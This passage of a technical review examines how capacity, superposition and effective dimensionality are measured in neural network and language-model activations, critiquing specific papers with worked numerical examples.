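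$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\Delta^2 + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/n}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{nD_a} + \dfrac{\Delta^2 s_b}{n} + \Delta^2 s_a}}$$

Here $a$ stands for teapots and $b$ for saucepans. $\Delta$ is the distance between the centres divided by $R_a$, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the variances of the two clouds along the line joining the centres, divided by $R_a^2$. The terms work as follows:

- Distance appears as $\Delta^2$ in the numerator. Centres that are further apart give fewer errors.
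- Radius matters in two ways. A larger radius makes $\Delta$ smaller, and a difference between the radii biases the classifier. The average of a few points from a large cloud tends to land far from its true centre, and so far from new points too, which makes the classifier favour the smaller cloud.
- Dimension appears as $1/(nD_a)$. The estimated teapot average is off in some random direction, and the error matters when a new teapot deviates in a similar direction. In a high-dimensional cloud, two random deviations are nearly perpendicular, so this rarely happens.
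- Overlap appears as $\Delta^2 s_a$ and $\Delta^2 s_b/n$. Variation along the line joining the centres moves new teapots towards the saucepans, and also makes the estimated saucepan average less accurate.

The bias can push accuracy on one concept below chance. Sorscher and colleagues tested a classifier on two flowers after one example of each, using an image-recognition network trained on other concepts. It recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. Accuracy was usually much higher, averaging 92.0% across pairs from 1,000 new concepts with one image per concept and 98.6% with five. The formula closely predicted the errors on individual pairs, both in the network and in recordings from 168 neurons in macaque visual cortex.

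As $n$ grows, every term with $n$ in it vanishes, and the SNR approaches $\Delta/(2\sqrt{s_a})$, the normalised margin from the start of the section. The overlap remains even when the averages are perfect, because new teapots still vary along the line.

The formula omits some smaller terms, and one of them may not be small for teapots. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, and the published version includes a term for how closely the two clouds' axes of variation align. If both clouds vary in exactly the same directions, this term equals the dimension term, so adding it doubles that term's contribution. Texts about teapots and saucepans probably do vary in similar ways, since both appear in places such as recipes and shop listings. In the earlier interference example, with a width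 of 4096 and 100 texts per item, the short formula gives an SNR of 0.99 and 16% errors. Adding the missing term gives an SNR of 0.75 and 23% errors, which matches the direct calculation.

### Why dimension hurts capacity but helps learning

With the radius held fixed, increasing the dimension of each cloud lowers capacity but can reduce a classifier's errors after it trains on a few examples. The effects differ because capacity and these errors depend on different points in the clouds and on different ways of finding the classifier's boundary.

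Suppose a cloud of radius 1, spread evenly across its dimensions, goes from 25 dimensions to 100. Its standard deviation along each direction falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so a typical point is less likely to cross a given boundary. But in the idealised clouds of capacity theory, for each of the 100 directions, some points still lie a full radius from the centre. Capacity requires all of these points to be on the correct side when many items are randomly labelled at once. It is also defined using the best possible boundary for known clouds, so there are no errors in estimated averages for higher dimensionality to reduce.

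The few-example formula describes the average error on one pair of items when the boundary is estimated from $n$ texts, so it is more relevant than capacity to whether a probe can tell a teapot from a saucepan in new texts. Capacity is more relevant to whether a layer can keep many items separable under arbitrary groupings. A fall in the PR of the teapot cloud could therefore be good or bad for identity, depending on which of these questions one is asking.

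Sorscher and colleagues see a design trade-off here between learning new concepts quickly and storing many familiar ones. In the early layers of their image networks, accuracy improved because dimension rose and overlap fell. In the last few layers, it improved because the centres moved apart, while dimension fell again. St-Yves and colleagues found that differences in accuracy across human visual cortex came from the distance between centres, whereas across most layers of image networks they came from dimension.

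### Two models with the same error rate

This example compares a reference model with two models that have lost some identity information. In all three, the teapot and saucepan clouds share 40 axes of variation, 20 wide ones with a variance of 1 and 20 narrow ones with a variance of 0.25. In the reference model, the clouds' centres are 2 apart along a narrow axis. In the second model, that distance is halved. In the third, the centres are still 2 apart, but the clouds are rotated so that a wide axis lies along the line between them.

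| | Reference | Centres closer | Spread turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Radius | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dimension (PR of each cloud) | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Share of variance along the line | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Average normalised margin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors with the true centres | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| Errors with ten texts per item | 20% | 41% | 25% |

Both damaged models have the same PR and normalised margin, so we need the distance between centres and the variance along the line to identify what went wrong in each. In the four-part formula, $\Delta$ has halved in one model and $q$ has quadrupled in the other, and either change halves the margin.

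The number of training texts also helps tell the two models apart. With ten texts per item, the model with closer centres makes many more errors, because the averages are poor estimates and the distance between the centres is small. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a course report by Kishida, describes a crossover from errors limited by dimension to errors limited by overlap. In this example, with the alignment term included, the two sources of noise are equal at about 170 texts per item when the centres are closer and about 11 when the spread has turned. Beyond 11 texts, more data helps the second model only modestly.

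With $n$ texts per item, errors in the two centroids add about $2R^2/n$ to the squared distance between them. With ten texts, that adds 5, so the true distances of 2 and 1 would look like 3.0 and 2.4, and the ratio between the models would shrink from 2 to about 1.2. The two-batch correction for the PR of centroids also works here. The inner product of the two batches' centroid differences estimates the squared distance.

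A trained probe may also hide some of the overlap. The nearest-average classifier always points along the line between the centres, but logistic regression can tilt away from noisy directions. Suppose the line lay halfway between a wide axis and a narrow one, with the centres still 2 apart. The nearest-average classifier would have an error rate of 10%, compared with 6% for the best linear probe. When a wide axis lies exactly along the line, as in the table, tilting doesn't help. These differences are a reason to measure the spread along both the line between the centres and the probe's direction.

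### Correlated centres and other assumptions

Capacity theory assumes that the centres and axes of the clouds point in random directions. But the centres of similar items, such as teapots and saucepans, are correlated because they share a category component. To correct for this in image networks, Li and colleagues project out the directions in which the centres are correlated before measuring capacity.

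This correction can greatly change the estimated capacity. Suppose each centre consists of a category component of length 1 and an individual component of length 0.3, and the clouds have 100 dimensions and a radius a tenth of the centre's length. The formula gives a capacity of 0.52. Removing the category component leaves centres of length 0.3, so the relative radius rises from 0.1 to 0.35 and the capacity falls to 0.08. A large mean shared by all activations inflates capacity in the same way and should be removed first. Context probably also makes clouds share axes of variation, and projecting out the centres' correlations doesn't correct for that.

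The few-example formula uses the measured distance and overlap for each pair, so the centres don't need to be random. It assumes that the classifier's noise is roughly Gaussian, which is plausible when a cloud has many dimensions but less plausible if, for example, teapot texts fall into two separate groups.

The definition of radius can also cause mistakes. In Kishida's simulations, errors kept falling past the level where the formula predicted they would plateau, which Kishida traces to an overlap term that was missing a factor of $1/D$. The likely cause is that Sorscher and colleagues define $R^2$ as an average over the cloud's axes. If the squared radii are variances, the terms are consistent only when $R^2$ is the sum of the squared radii, as it is here.

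### Capacity in language models

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of language-model activations for sentences in five sentiment categories. Adding an instruction or worked examples to the prompt raised capacity at the last token. With instructions, most of the gain came from lower-dimensional clouds and changes in the clouds' relative arrangement. They measured dimension by participation ratio and radius by the largest distance between two points in a cloud, so these differ from the anchor-point dimension and radius in the capacity formula.

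They also found that a model's answers can be a poor measure of how separable its activations are. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples they chose, while capacity at the final layer hardly changed. They attribute the failures to a mismatch between the activations and the model's output layer. A small model that fails to name a teapot may likewise have activations that perfectly separate teapots from other objects.

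Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked capacity as a model wrote out its reasoning. They gave 256 nested true-or-false expressions to Ministral 3 8B Reasoning and grouped its activations by the correct answer to one step at a time. Capacity for a step rose just before the model wrote that step's result, dropped soon afterwards, and rose again when a later step needed the result. Trained probes stayed accurate long after capacity had fallen. PR and the nonlinear TwoNN estimate both remained near 10 throughout, so neither dimension estimate reflected these changes in separability.

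Chun, Polo and Chung argue that capacity avoids the problems of probe training because it requires no choice of penalty and no split into training and test texts. Capacity also handles the width confound better than training accuracy does. For 256 unrelated activations with random labels, the smallest separating subspace would have about 128 dimensions in any sufficiently wide layer, so a much smaller value indicates some structure in the data. But without held-out texts, that structure could be a quirk of wording. Both studies also used a few broad classes instead of individual items, and neither measured how capacity changes with model size.

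## Measures that estimate superposition directly

Researchers can compute dimensionality, probe margins and manifold capacity without knowing the feature directions, but none of these gives the number of features or the overlap between them. Other measures are designed to estimate those two quantities. The most exact ones require the feature directions, so they are mostly limited to toy models. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the directions first or look for overlap among vectors they can observe, such as token embeddings.

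### The share of a dimension that each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature $i$ as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature at right angles to all the others gets 1. A feature the network doesn't represent gets 0.

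Two opposite features in one dimension have the directions $1$ and $-1$. Each has a squared overlap of 1 with itself and 1 with the other, so each gets $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more features at 144 degrees, which gives

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2\cos^2 72^\circ + 2\cos^2 144^\circ} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.19 + 1.31} = \frac{2}{5}$$

The five shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

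Scherlis and colleagues use a similar quantity called feature capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2}$$

Shi and colleagues point out that multiplying the numerator and denominator of $D_i$ by $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ gives $C_i$, so the two are identical. They also give the main constraint, that the capacities cannot add up to more than the layer's width.

The total therefore does not count features. If the features are independent, with equal variances and equal total overlaps, the total equals the participation ratio (PR) and, like the PR, levels off at the width. The average is more useful. For $d$ features with random directions at width $m$, it is about $1/(1 + d/m)$, so at a width of 512 it falls from 0.20 with 2,000 features to 0.025 with 20,000.

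Elhage and colleagues also use a cruder average, which they call dimensions per feature: the width divided by the sum of all the squared weights. They trained toy networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and found that this average tended to stay at 1 and at 1/2 as they varied the sparsity. At 1/2, the features came in opposite pairs. The average works only if every represented feature has a length of about 1, because doubling all the weights divides it by four, though it does not change $D_i$.

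$D_i$ also misses some differences that affect decoding. Squaring the overlaps removes their sign, so two features stored along the same direction get 1/2 each, just as two opposite features do. A ReLU decoder can separate opposite features if they seldom occur together, but no decoder can tell which of two features with the same direction is active. A feature of length 0.01 at right angles to all the others gets the maximum score of 1, even though slight noise would hide it.

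Like the PR, $D_i$ does not measure how often features are active. If every feature has length 1 and takes the value 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the variance of the interference is about $p\,(1/D_i - 1)$, which grows with $p$ while $D_i$ stays the same.

### Counting the features a decoder can read

Shi and colleagues propose two measures that take the decoder into account. The packing degree is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover, divided by the width:

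$$\kappa_\varepsilon(W; \Psi) = \frac{1}{m} \max |F|$$

Here $F$ is a set of features that meets both conditions of the definition of superposition, with tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a decoder from the class $\Psi$. A packing degree above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than dimensions, which is the strict claim about small models. For two rare features in opposite directions, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed, but 0 if the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is below one half.

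The measure can be nearly useless if the decoder class is too restricted or too flexible. If the features are uncorrelated, the earlier limit on linear decoders means that at most $m/(1-\varepsilon)$ features can meet the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the linear packing degree can't exceed 1.11, however many features the layer stores. With unrestricted decoders and perfect precision, the packing degree has no upper limit. For example, three binary features can share one dimension as $h = f_1 + 2f_2 + 4f_3$, because every integer from 0 to 7 corresponds to exactly one combination. This gives a packing degree of 3, and more features can be added in the same way. A useful comparison needs a decoder between these extremes and a realistic amount of noise.

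Values of 1 or less can also be misleading. A layer with perfectly orthogonal features scores 0, because none of them overlap. Tilting each feature slightly towards another raises the score to 1, even though the features are still nearly orthogonal.

The second measure, the superposition benefit, asks whether overlapping was worthwhile:

$$S(W) = \min_{W'} R^*(W') - R^*(W)$$

$R^*$ is the lowest total squared error that a decoder of the chosen class can reach, and $W'$ ranges over arrangements of the same width without overlapping features. Suppose two independent binary features, each active on 10% of inputs, share one dimension. Giving the dimension to one feature and always guessing the other's average leaves an error of 0.09. Assigning the features opposite directions and using the best possible decoder leaves an error of 0.02, so the benefit is 0.07. If each feature is active on half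 of inputs, the benefit is zero.

Both measures require the feature directions and the joint distribution of the feature values. The benefit also requires finding the best orthogonal arrangement. Shi and colleagues note that the toy-model experiments don't find it, because they report the arrangements that training happened to reach.

### The frame operator

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, study all the overlaps at once through the frame operator, an $m \times m$ matrix:

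$$WW^\top = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top$$

If the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, this matrix is the covariance of the activations, and its eigenvalues are the spectrum from which one computes the PR. What the feature directions add is where each feature lies in that spectrum. Ivanov and colleagues show that

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\bar{\lambda}_i}$$

where $\bar{\lambda}_i$ is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the feature's squared length that lies along its eigenvector.

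Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the third axis. The eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so the first three features get 2/3 of a dimension each and the other two get 1/2 each. The two groups have different eigenvalues and therefore don't interfere with each other, which would be harder to see from a list of five separate directions.

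Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, at widths from 16 to 512. In nearly all of them, the feature dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the width. They prove that when the sum equals the width, each feature lies entirely within one eigenspace (the set of directions that share an eigenvalue), and the features in each eigenspace are spread evenly. The fit was slightly worse when features were very sparse, as they are likely to be in language models. They have checked the fit only in toy models.

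As with the PR, the eigenvalues alone can't reveal superposition. For example, a pentagon of unit vectors has the same eigenvalues as two orthogonal features with squared lengths of 2.5. One can compute the frame operator of any weight matrix, but the result is not very informative about superposition unless the columns are features.

### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features without knowing their directions. The steps are:

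1. Record a layer's activations on many inputs and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. The SAE turns each activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers, $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b)$, and rebuilds $h$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by $z$. Its entries are called latents. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, which favours using few latents at a time.
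2. Add up each latent's values over all the inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent $i$ a share $p_i$.
3. Compute the effective number of features from the entropy of the shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

4. Divide by the width. A ratio above 1 counts as superposition.

If four latents have shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the effective number is 3.3, and in a layer with two dimensions the ratio is 1.65. The formula is the same as for effective rank, with latents in place of eigenvalues. A layer of width $m$ has only $m$ eigenvalues, so its effective rank can't exceed $m$. Bereska and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to find duplicate latents from the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix. The main advantage of counting latents is that their number isn't limited by the layer's width.

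They interpret $N_{\text{eff}}$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to avoid interference. That seems too strong, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ is only the number of equally used latents that would have the same entropy, and it ignores the angles between the latents' directions. An SAE also needs two latents for a coordinate that takes both positive and negative values, because a latent can't be negative. A layer with $m$ independent coordinates of this kind could then score a ratio of 2. Whether this is superposition depends on whether the two ends of a coordinate, such as "hot" and "cold", count as two features or one.

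### How well the count has held up

The best test used toy networks, where reference values can be calculated from the weights. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 networks to store 20 features in 5 dimensions at different levels of sparsity, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each. The resulting ratios had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. Applying the sum of squared weights to the SAEs instead gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the reference values ranged from 1 to 4. A high correlation means that the method ranks networks well, but not that it counts their features correctly.

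The other results are more like plausibility checks, since nobody knows the true number of features:

- **Dropout**, which randomly switches off neurons during training, cut the effective number of features by up to half in small networks that compute parities. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, so the measure does separate the two phenomena. Bereska and colleagues suggest that spreading each feature over several neurons leaves room for fewer features. But accuracy fell too, so the networks may also have learned less of the task.
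- **Sorting and reversing sequences** gave about 10 and 12 effective features. As they compressed the networks, the ratio rose from about 0.3 to 1 and stopped there. Further compression made performance collapse. This is what one would expect if the features are active on most inputs, because superposition only pays for sparse features.
- **Grokking** is when a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise after much more training. In a network learning addition modulo 53, the count dropped sharply at that moment. Over training, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, another measure of complexity.

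The paper's language-model test used existing SAEs for Pythia-70M, the smallest model in a family built for research. In one early MLP layer, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper gives two inconsistent values for the effective number, 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. These are roughly 11 and 20 times the width, so either value, taken literally, would imply heavy superposition. MLP layers had the highest counts and attention layers the lowest. Across depth, the count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again before a final drop.

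### Dictionary size and training

$N_{\text{eff}}$ can't be larger than the number of latents, which the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several, for example by replacing "teapot" with "teapot in a recipe" and "teapot in a shop listing".

Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons and dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. With a penalty $\lambda$ of at least 0.1, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing throughout, and with a penalty of 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether. The count also levelled off with more data, after about 20,000 samples in Pythia-70M. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not reading the count as a literal number of features. Even under identical settings, a different random start can give a different count for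 the same network.

The assumption behind SAEs, that activations are sparse sums of feature directions, has some support. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton found that language-model activations fit this description significantly better than control datasets did. The sums were sparsest in the first and last layers. But this doesn't show that a particular SAE has found the right directions.

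Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues about SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including how well a verbal description predicts when a latent is active. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that the latents correspond to the model's own features, and the same problem affects a count of the latents. An obvious control is to compute $N_{\text{eff}}$ with a nearly random SAE as well. If the two counts are similar, the count probably reflects the SAE more than the model.

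### Overlaps between token embeddings

Token embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents each token at its input, are easier to study because anyone can read them from the weights. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings in dozens of open models and summarised each model by

$$\epsilon = \mu + 2\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosines. The idea is that overlaps below this threshold are incidental, while most of those above it come from related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats".

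The models fell into a high class, with $\epsilon$ above 0.2, and a low class, with $\epsilon$ at about 0.1 or below. Small models were mostly in the high class, which is consistent with the conjecture, but nearly all the models in that class also have tied embeddings, where the same matrix serves as the input embedding and the language-model head. In untied models, a token's vectors in the two matrices are largely orthogonal, so tying forces one vector to serve two rather different purposes. Width doesn't fully explain the split, since TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 1B both have a width of 2,048, but $\epsilon$ is 0.06 for TinyLlama and 0.28 for Llama. Tying doesn't fully explain it either, since a few tied models are in the low class and some untied ones are in the high class.

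Guha concludes that the first class of models doesn't use superposition at the level of embeddings, but this doesn't follow. The average cosine in these models is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which a mean shared by all the embeddings can produce. Subtracting that mean before computing the cosines would remove its effect. As with the language-model head, there are also too many tokens for all their vectors to be orthogonal.

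Within the second class, Guha finds that wider models usually have a lower $\epsilon$ and suggests that they tend towards cleaner separation. But random vectors also overlap less as width increases, with an $\epsilon$ of $2/\sqrt{m}$. The table compares Guha's values for three models with this baseline.

| Model | Width | $\epsilon$ | Random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
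| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

The embeddings of the larger models overlap more than random vectors do. The same pattern holds for Llama 2, with ratios of 2.1, 2.4 and 4.5 for its three sizes.

Guha also converts $\epsilon$ into a capacity, the number of directions that could fit in the layer if no two overlapped by more than $\epsilon$. The simpler version of the formula, fitted to sets of up to 32,000 artificially optimised vectors, is

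$$N_{\max} = m\, e^{m\epsilon^2/1.293}$$

For Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.0645, this gives about 2.2 billion directions. A version with more parameters, which Guha uses for the published estimates, gives 40 million. Both versions fit the artificial data closely, so the difference comes from extrapolating far beyond it.

The formula also treats $\epsilon$ as the largest overlap between any two vectors, whereas in the embeddings it is a threshold that some pairs exceed. A set of 32,000 random vectors as wide as Llama 2 7B's embeddings would have a $\mu + 2\sigma$ of only 0.031, so it would easily pass the test that the embeddings pass. This weakens Guha's argument that trained embeddings must be packed much better than random vectors, which relies on a formula that allows only 277 random directions in Llama 2 7B, a model with 32,000 tokens. As Guha acknowledges,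 capacity describes how many directions could exist, not how many features the model has learned.

### Overlaps between probe subspaces

Another approach is to train probes for several properties and check whether their directions overlap. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, did this for arithmetic in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They recorded activations at the equals sign of problems such as 23 × 17 = and studied properties such as the units digit of the answer and the carry. For each property, they computed the mean activation for every value and kept the directions along which these means differed more than they would with shuffled labels. These directions span a subspace, typically of about nine dimensions.

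To compare two subspaces with orthonormal bases $B_1$ and $B_2$, they used the smallest principal angle, which is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other:

$$\cos\theta = \text{largest singular value of } B_1^\top B_2$$

They counted two properties as superposed if this angle was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for random subspaces of the same sizes. Between 78% and 91% of pairs met this criterion, depending on the model and task.

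Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the overlap to dependence between the labels. In 23 × 17, the product of the units digits is 21, which fixes both the units digit of the answer and the carry. Parity depends on the units digit alone. The centroid for even numbers is an average of the centroids for units digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the parity direction lies inside the units-digit subspace. The angle between them is zero whether or not the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

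Identity probes have the same problem. Suppose the individual components for teapots, saucepans and colanders are at right angles and equally long. The direction that separates teapots from saucepans is $u_{\text{teapot}} - u_{\text{saucepan}}$, and the direction that separates teapots from colanders is $u_{\text{teapot}} - u_{\text{colander}}$. Their cosine is 0.5 because both contain the teapot component. Overlap between probes is evidence of superposition only if the labels vary independently, as the object in a text and its language might.

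Sparse probing, an older method, restricts a linear probe to a few neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses it to look for features that need only one neuron and features spread over several. If a feature needs several polysemantic neurons, superposition is one possible reason. But the rotated "French" and "dog" features from the first section each need two neurons even though they are orthogonal. Sparse probing therefore works only where the neurons form a privileged basis, and even there it doesn't count the features.

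### Comparing models of different widths

The conjecture concerns models of different widths, and few of these measures allow a direct comparison.

| Measure | What it requires | Comparison across widths |
|---|---|---|
| Average feature dimensionality | All feature directions | Yes, for the same set of features |
| Packing degree | Directions, feature distribution, decoder and tolerance | Yes, if everything except the directions is the same |
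| Superposition benefit | The same, without a tolerance | Only with care, because the orthogonal baseline improves with width |
| Frame operator eigenvalues | All feature directions for a link to individual features | Only after scaling all features to the same length |
| Effective number of SAE latents | Activations and a trained SAE | Only with matched SAEs and a count that has levelled off |
| Embedding overlap | Embedding matrix | Only relative to random vectors, and not between tied and untied models |
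| Angle between probe subspaces | Activations and labels | Only relative to random subspaces, with unrelated labels |
| Sparse probing | Neuron activations and labels | Poor, because a wider layer offers more neurons to choose from |

Average feature dimensionality is lower when the same number of features is crowded into a narrower layer, as one would want. With 20,000 random features, it is 0.025 at a width of 512 and 0.17 at a width of 4,096.

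Angles between subspaces need to be compared with a random baseline, which depends on the model's width. The smallest angle between two random nine-dimensional subspaces is roughly 85 degrees at a width of 4,096 and 75 degrees at a width of 512. Kumar and colleagues used such a baseline, but all three of their models have a width of 4,096.

The SAE count is the only measure here that estimates the number of features in the hidden layers of a trained model, but matching SAEs across models of different widths is difficult. If each SAE has four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, the count cannot exceed 2,048 at a width of 512 or 16,384 at a width of 4,096. The wider model may then appear to have more features only because its SAE has more latents. If both SAEs have 32,768 latents, the ratio of features to dimensions can reach 64 in the narrow layer but only 8 in the wide one,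 which favours the conjecture. A fair comparison would increase the number of latents in both SAEs until both counts level off.

As with probes, the penalty must match across models. If one model's activations are 10 times larger, the same $\lambda$ is effectively 10 times weaker, so the activations should be rescaled to a common size. Bereska and colleagues compared image classifiers of different widths, but only by how much each network's count changed relative to its own baseline. The only language model they measured was Pythia-70M, and they left models with billions of parameters to future work.

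## Effective dimensionality in models of different sizes

Measuring effective dimensionality takes much less compute than counting SAE latents, and researchers have done it in models with 14 million to 120 billion parameters. According to the first part of the conjecture, smaller models should have lower values. Whether the results match this prediction depends heavily on the measure, because some kinds of dimensionality grow in proportion to width and others hardly change.

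### Counting principal components

The number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance grows most clearly with model size. Lee and colleagues computed this number for seven Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using the last token of 10,000 sequences of 17 words and averaging over layers. In every case, the number grew almost perfectly linearly with model width. On ordinary text, it rose by about 0.81 for each extra dimension of width. On sentences from their artificial grammar, it rose by 0.46, or by 0.36 when they tied neighbouring words together in groups of four so that the sentences varied in fewer ways.

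This agrees with the conjecture, but a 99% threshold includes nearly every direction with any variance. Suppose that in every model, 50 strong directions share 95% of the variance equally, and the other directions share the remaining 5% equally.

| Width | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 99% of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 48 | 420 | 55 |
| 4096 | 48 | 3,287 | 55 |

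The 99% count grows by 0.8 components per dimension of width, almost exactly the slope that Lee and colleagues found on ordinary text. The other two measures don't change with width. Their result therefore shows that wider models have a little variance in more directions, but not that they have more strong directions.

The artificial grammar gives another reason for caution. Each sentence has 12 slots, each filled by one of 50 words. If every word added its own fixed vector to the final activation, the sentences would vary along at most 12 × 49 = 588 directions. But a slope of 0.46 implies about 1,650 more components at a width of 4096 than at a width of 512. Most of these extra components must reflect something other than individual words, such as combinations of words or small irregularities.

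Lee and colleagues also computed the PR but chose not to interpret it. On coherent sentences it was lower than the nonlinear TwoNN estimate, which they considered mathematically impossible, since a curved surface can't have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. But that limit applies to the number of directions with any variance, and PR falls far below that number when a few directions dominate. A few dominant directions are the most likely reason for the low PR here, so the result is informative.

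### Nearest-neighbour estimates

TwoNN gave values of around ten at every size, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it is robust to width. However, its slope on ordinary text was 0.0017 per dimension of width, which adds up to about 6 dimensions between widths of 512 and 4096. That is a large increase for a quantity of around ten. The slope was statistically significant, although the slopes for coherent sentences from the grammar were not. It seems fairer to say that the TwoNN estimate grows slowly with width than that it doesn't grow.

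Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found similarly low dimensionality in 28 open models. They applied several nearest-neighbour estimators at each layer to the last token of multiple-choice prompts on topics such as news, sentiment and school subjects. Most estimates fell between 5 and 38. The paper gives the models' widths as 768 to 4,096, but the models it lists range from 128 to 5,120.

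In most models, the dimension of the MLP output rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. (The MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token position separately, and it adds its output to the residual stream.) Joshi and colleagues say that larger models tend to peak earlier and end at a lower dimension. Their values for the last layer don't support the second claim very well. From GPT-2 to GPT-2 XL, the estimate rose on all nine datasets they tabulate, by between 1.4 and 4.0 dimensions. From Llama 2 7B to 13B, it rose on six and fell on three.

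Other differences between models can affect effective dimensionality more than size does. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have the same width, but tuning lowered the estimated dimensionality on all nine datasets. On a set of film reviews, it fell from 18.6 to 9.4 while accuracy rose from 59% to 78%. Adding worked examples to the prompt also tended to lower the final-layer dimensionality. A low value can therefore mean that a model has discarded variation irrelevant to the question, rather than that it lacks the capacity to represent it.

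The GPT-2 models, by contrast, were close to chance on most of these tasks, so it isn't clear what their dimensions describe. Differences between GPT-2 and Llama could reflect whether a model can do the task at all. The curves have similar shapes across sizes when layers are aligned by relative depth, which is a good reason to compare the middle layers of two models rather than, say, layer 12 of each.

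### Participation ratios above 7 billion parameters

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured PR in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths from 2,880 to 8,192. The method splits each last-token activation into four perpendicular parts:

- P is the component along the output vector of the token the model is about to predict.
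- D contains the strongest principal components of what remains. Their number is the PR of the remainder, rounded.
- S contains the next strongest group, chosen in the same way after removing D.
- F is everything else.

One set has 224 prompts, made from 14 questions with one-token answers, with each question worded 16 ways. Another has 96 openings for open-ended stories. The table gives PRs averaged over five depths for eight of the ten instruction-tuned models.

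| Model | Width | D, fixed answers | F, fixed answers | D, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 2.3 | 48.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 64.7 | 17.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4.7 | 44.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 4,096 | 5.0 | 61.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 42.5 | 12.8 |

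None of the three columns rises with width. Across the ten models, the correlation between width and the PR of D was 0.27 for fixed answers and −0.29 for open-ended prompts, and neither is distinguishable from zero with so few models. The PR of S stayed near 10.5. Three models of width 4,096 range from 9.3 to 23.4 on the open-ended prompts, so architecture and training evidently matter more than width. Guda concludes that extra width gives a model more room without making it use more effective dimensions, and that the prompts determine how many it uses.

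The second half of that conclusion is convincing, but it weakens the first. The 16 wordings of each question come from four surface features, such as the output format, each with two settings. Guda reports that D mostly tracks these features and that S tracks which question the prompt asks. Four two-way features can produce up to four directions if they act independently, and 14 questions can produce up to 13. The measured values, about 4 and 10.5, are close to these limits. Wide and narrow models may both need only a few directions to represent prompts that vary in only a few ways. A larger and more varied set of texts could still reveal a difference.

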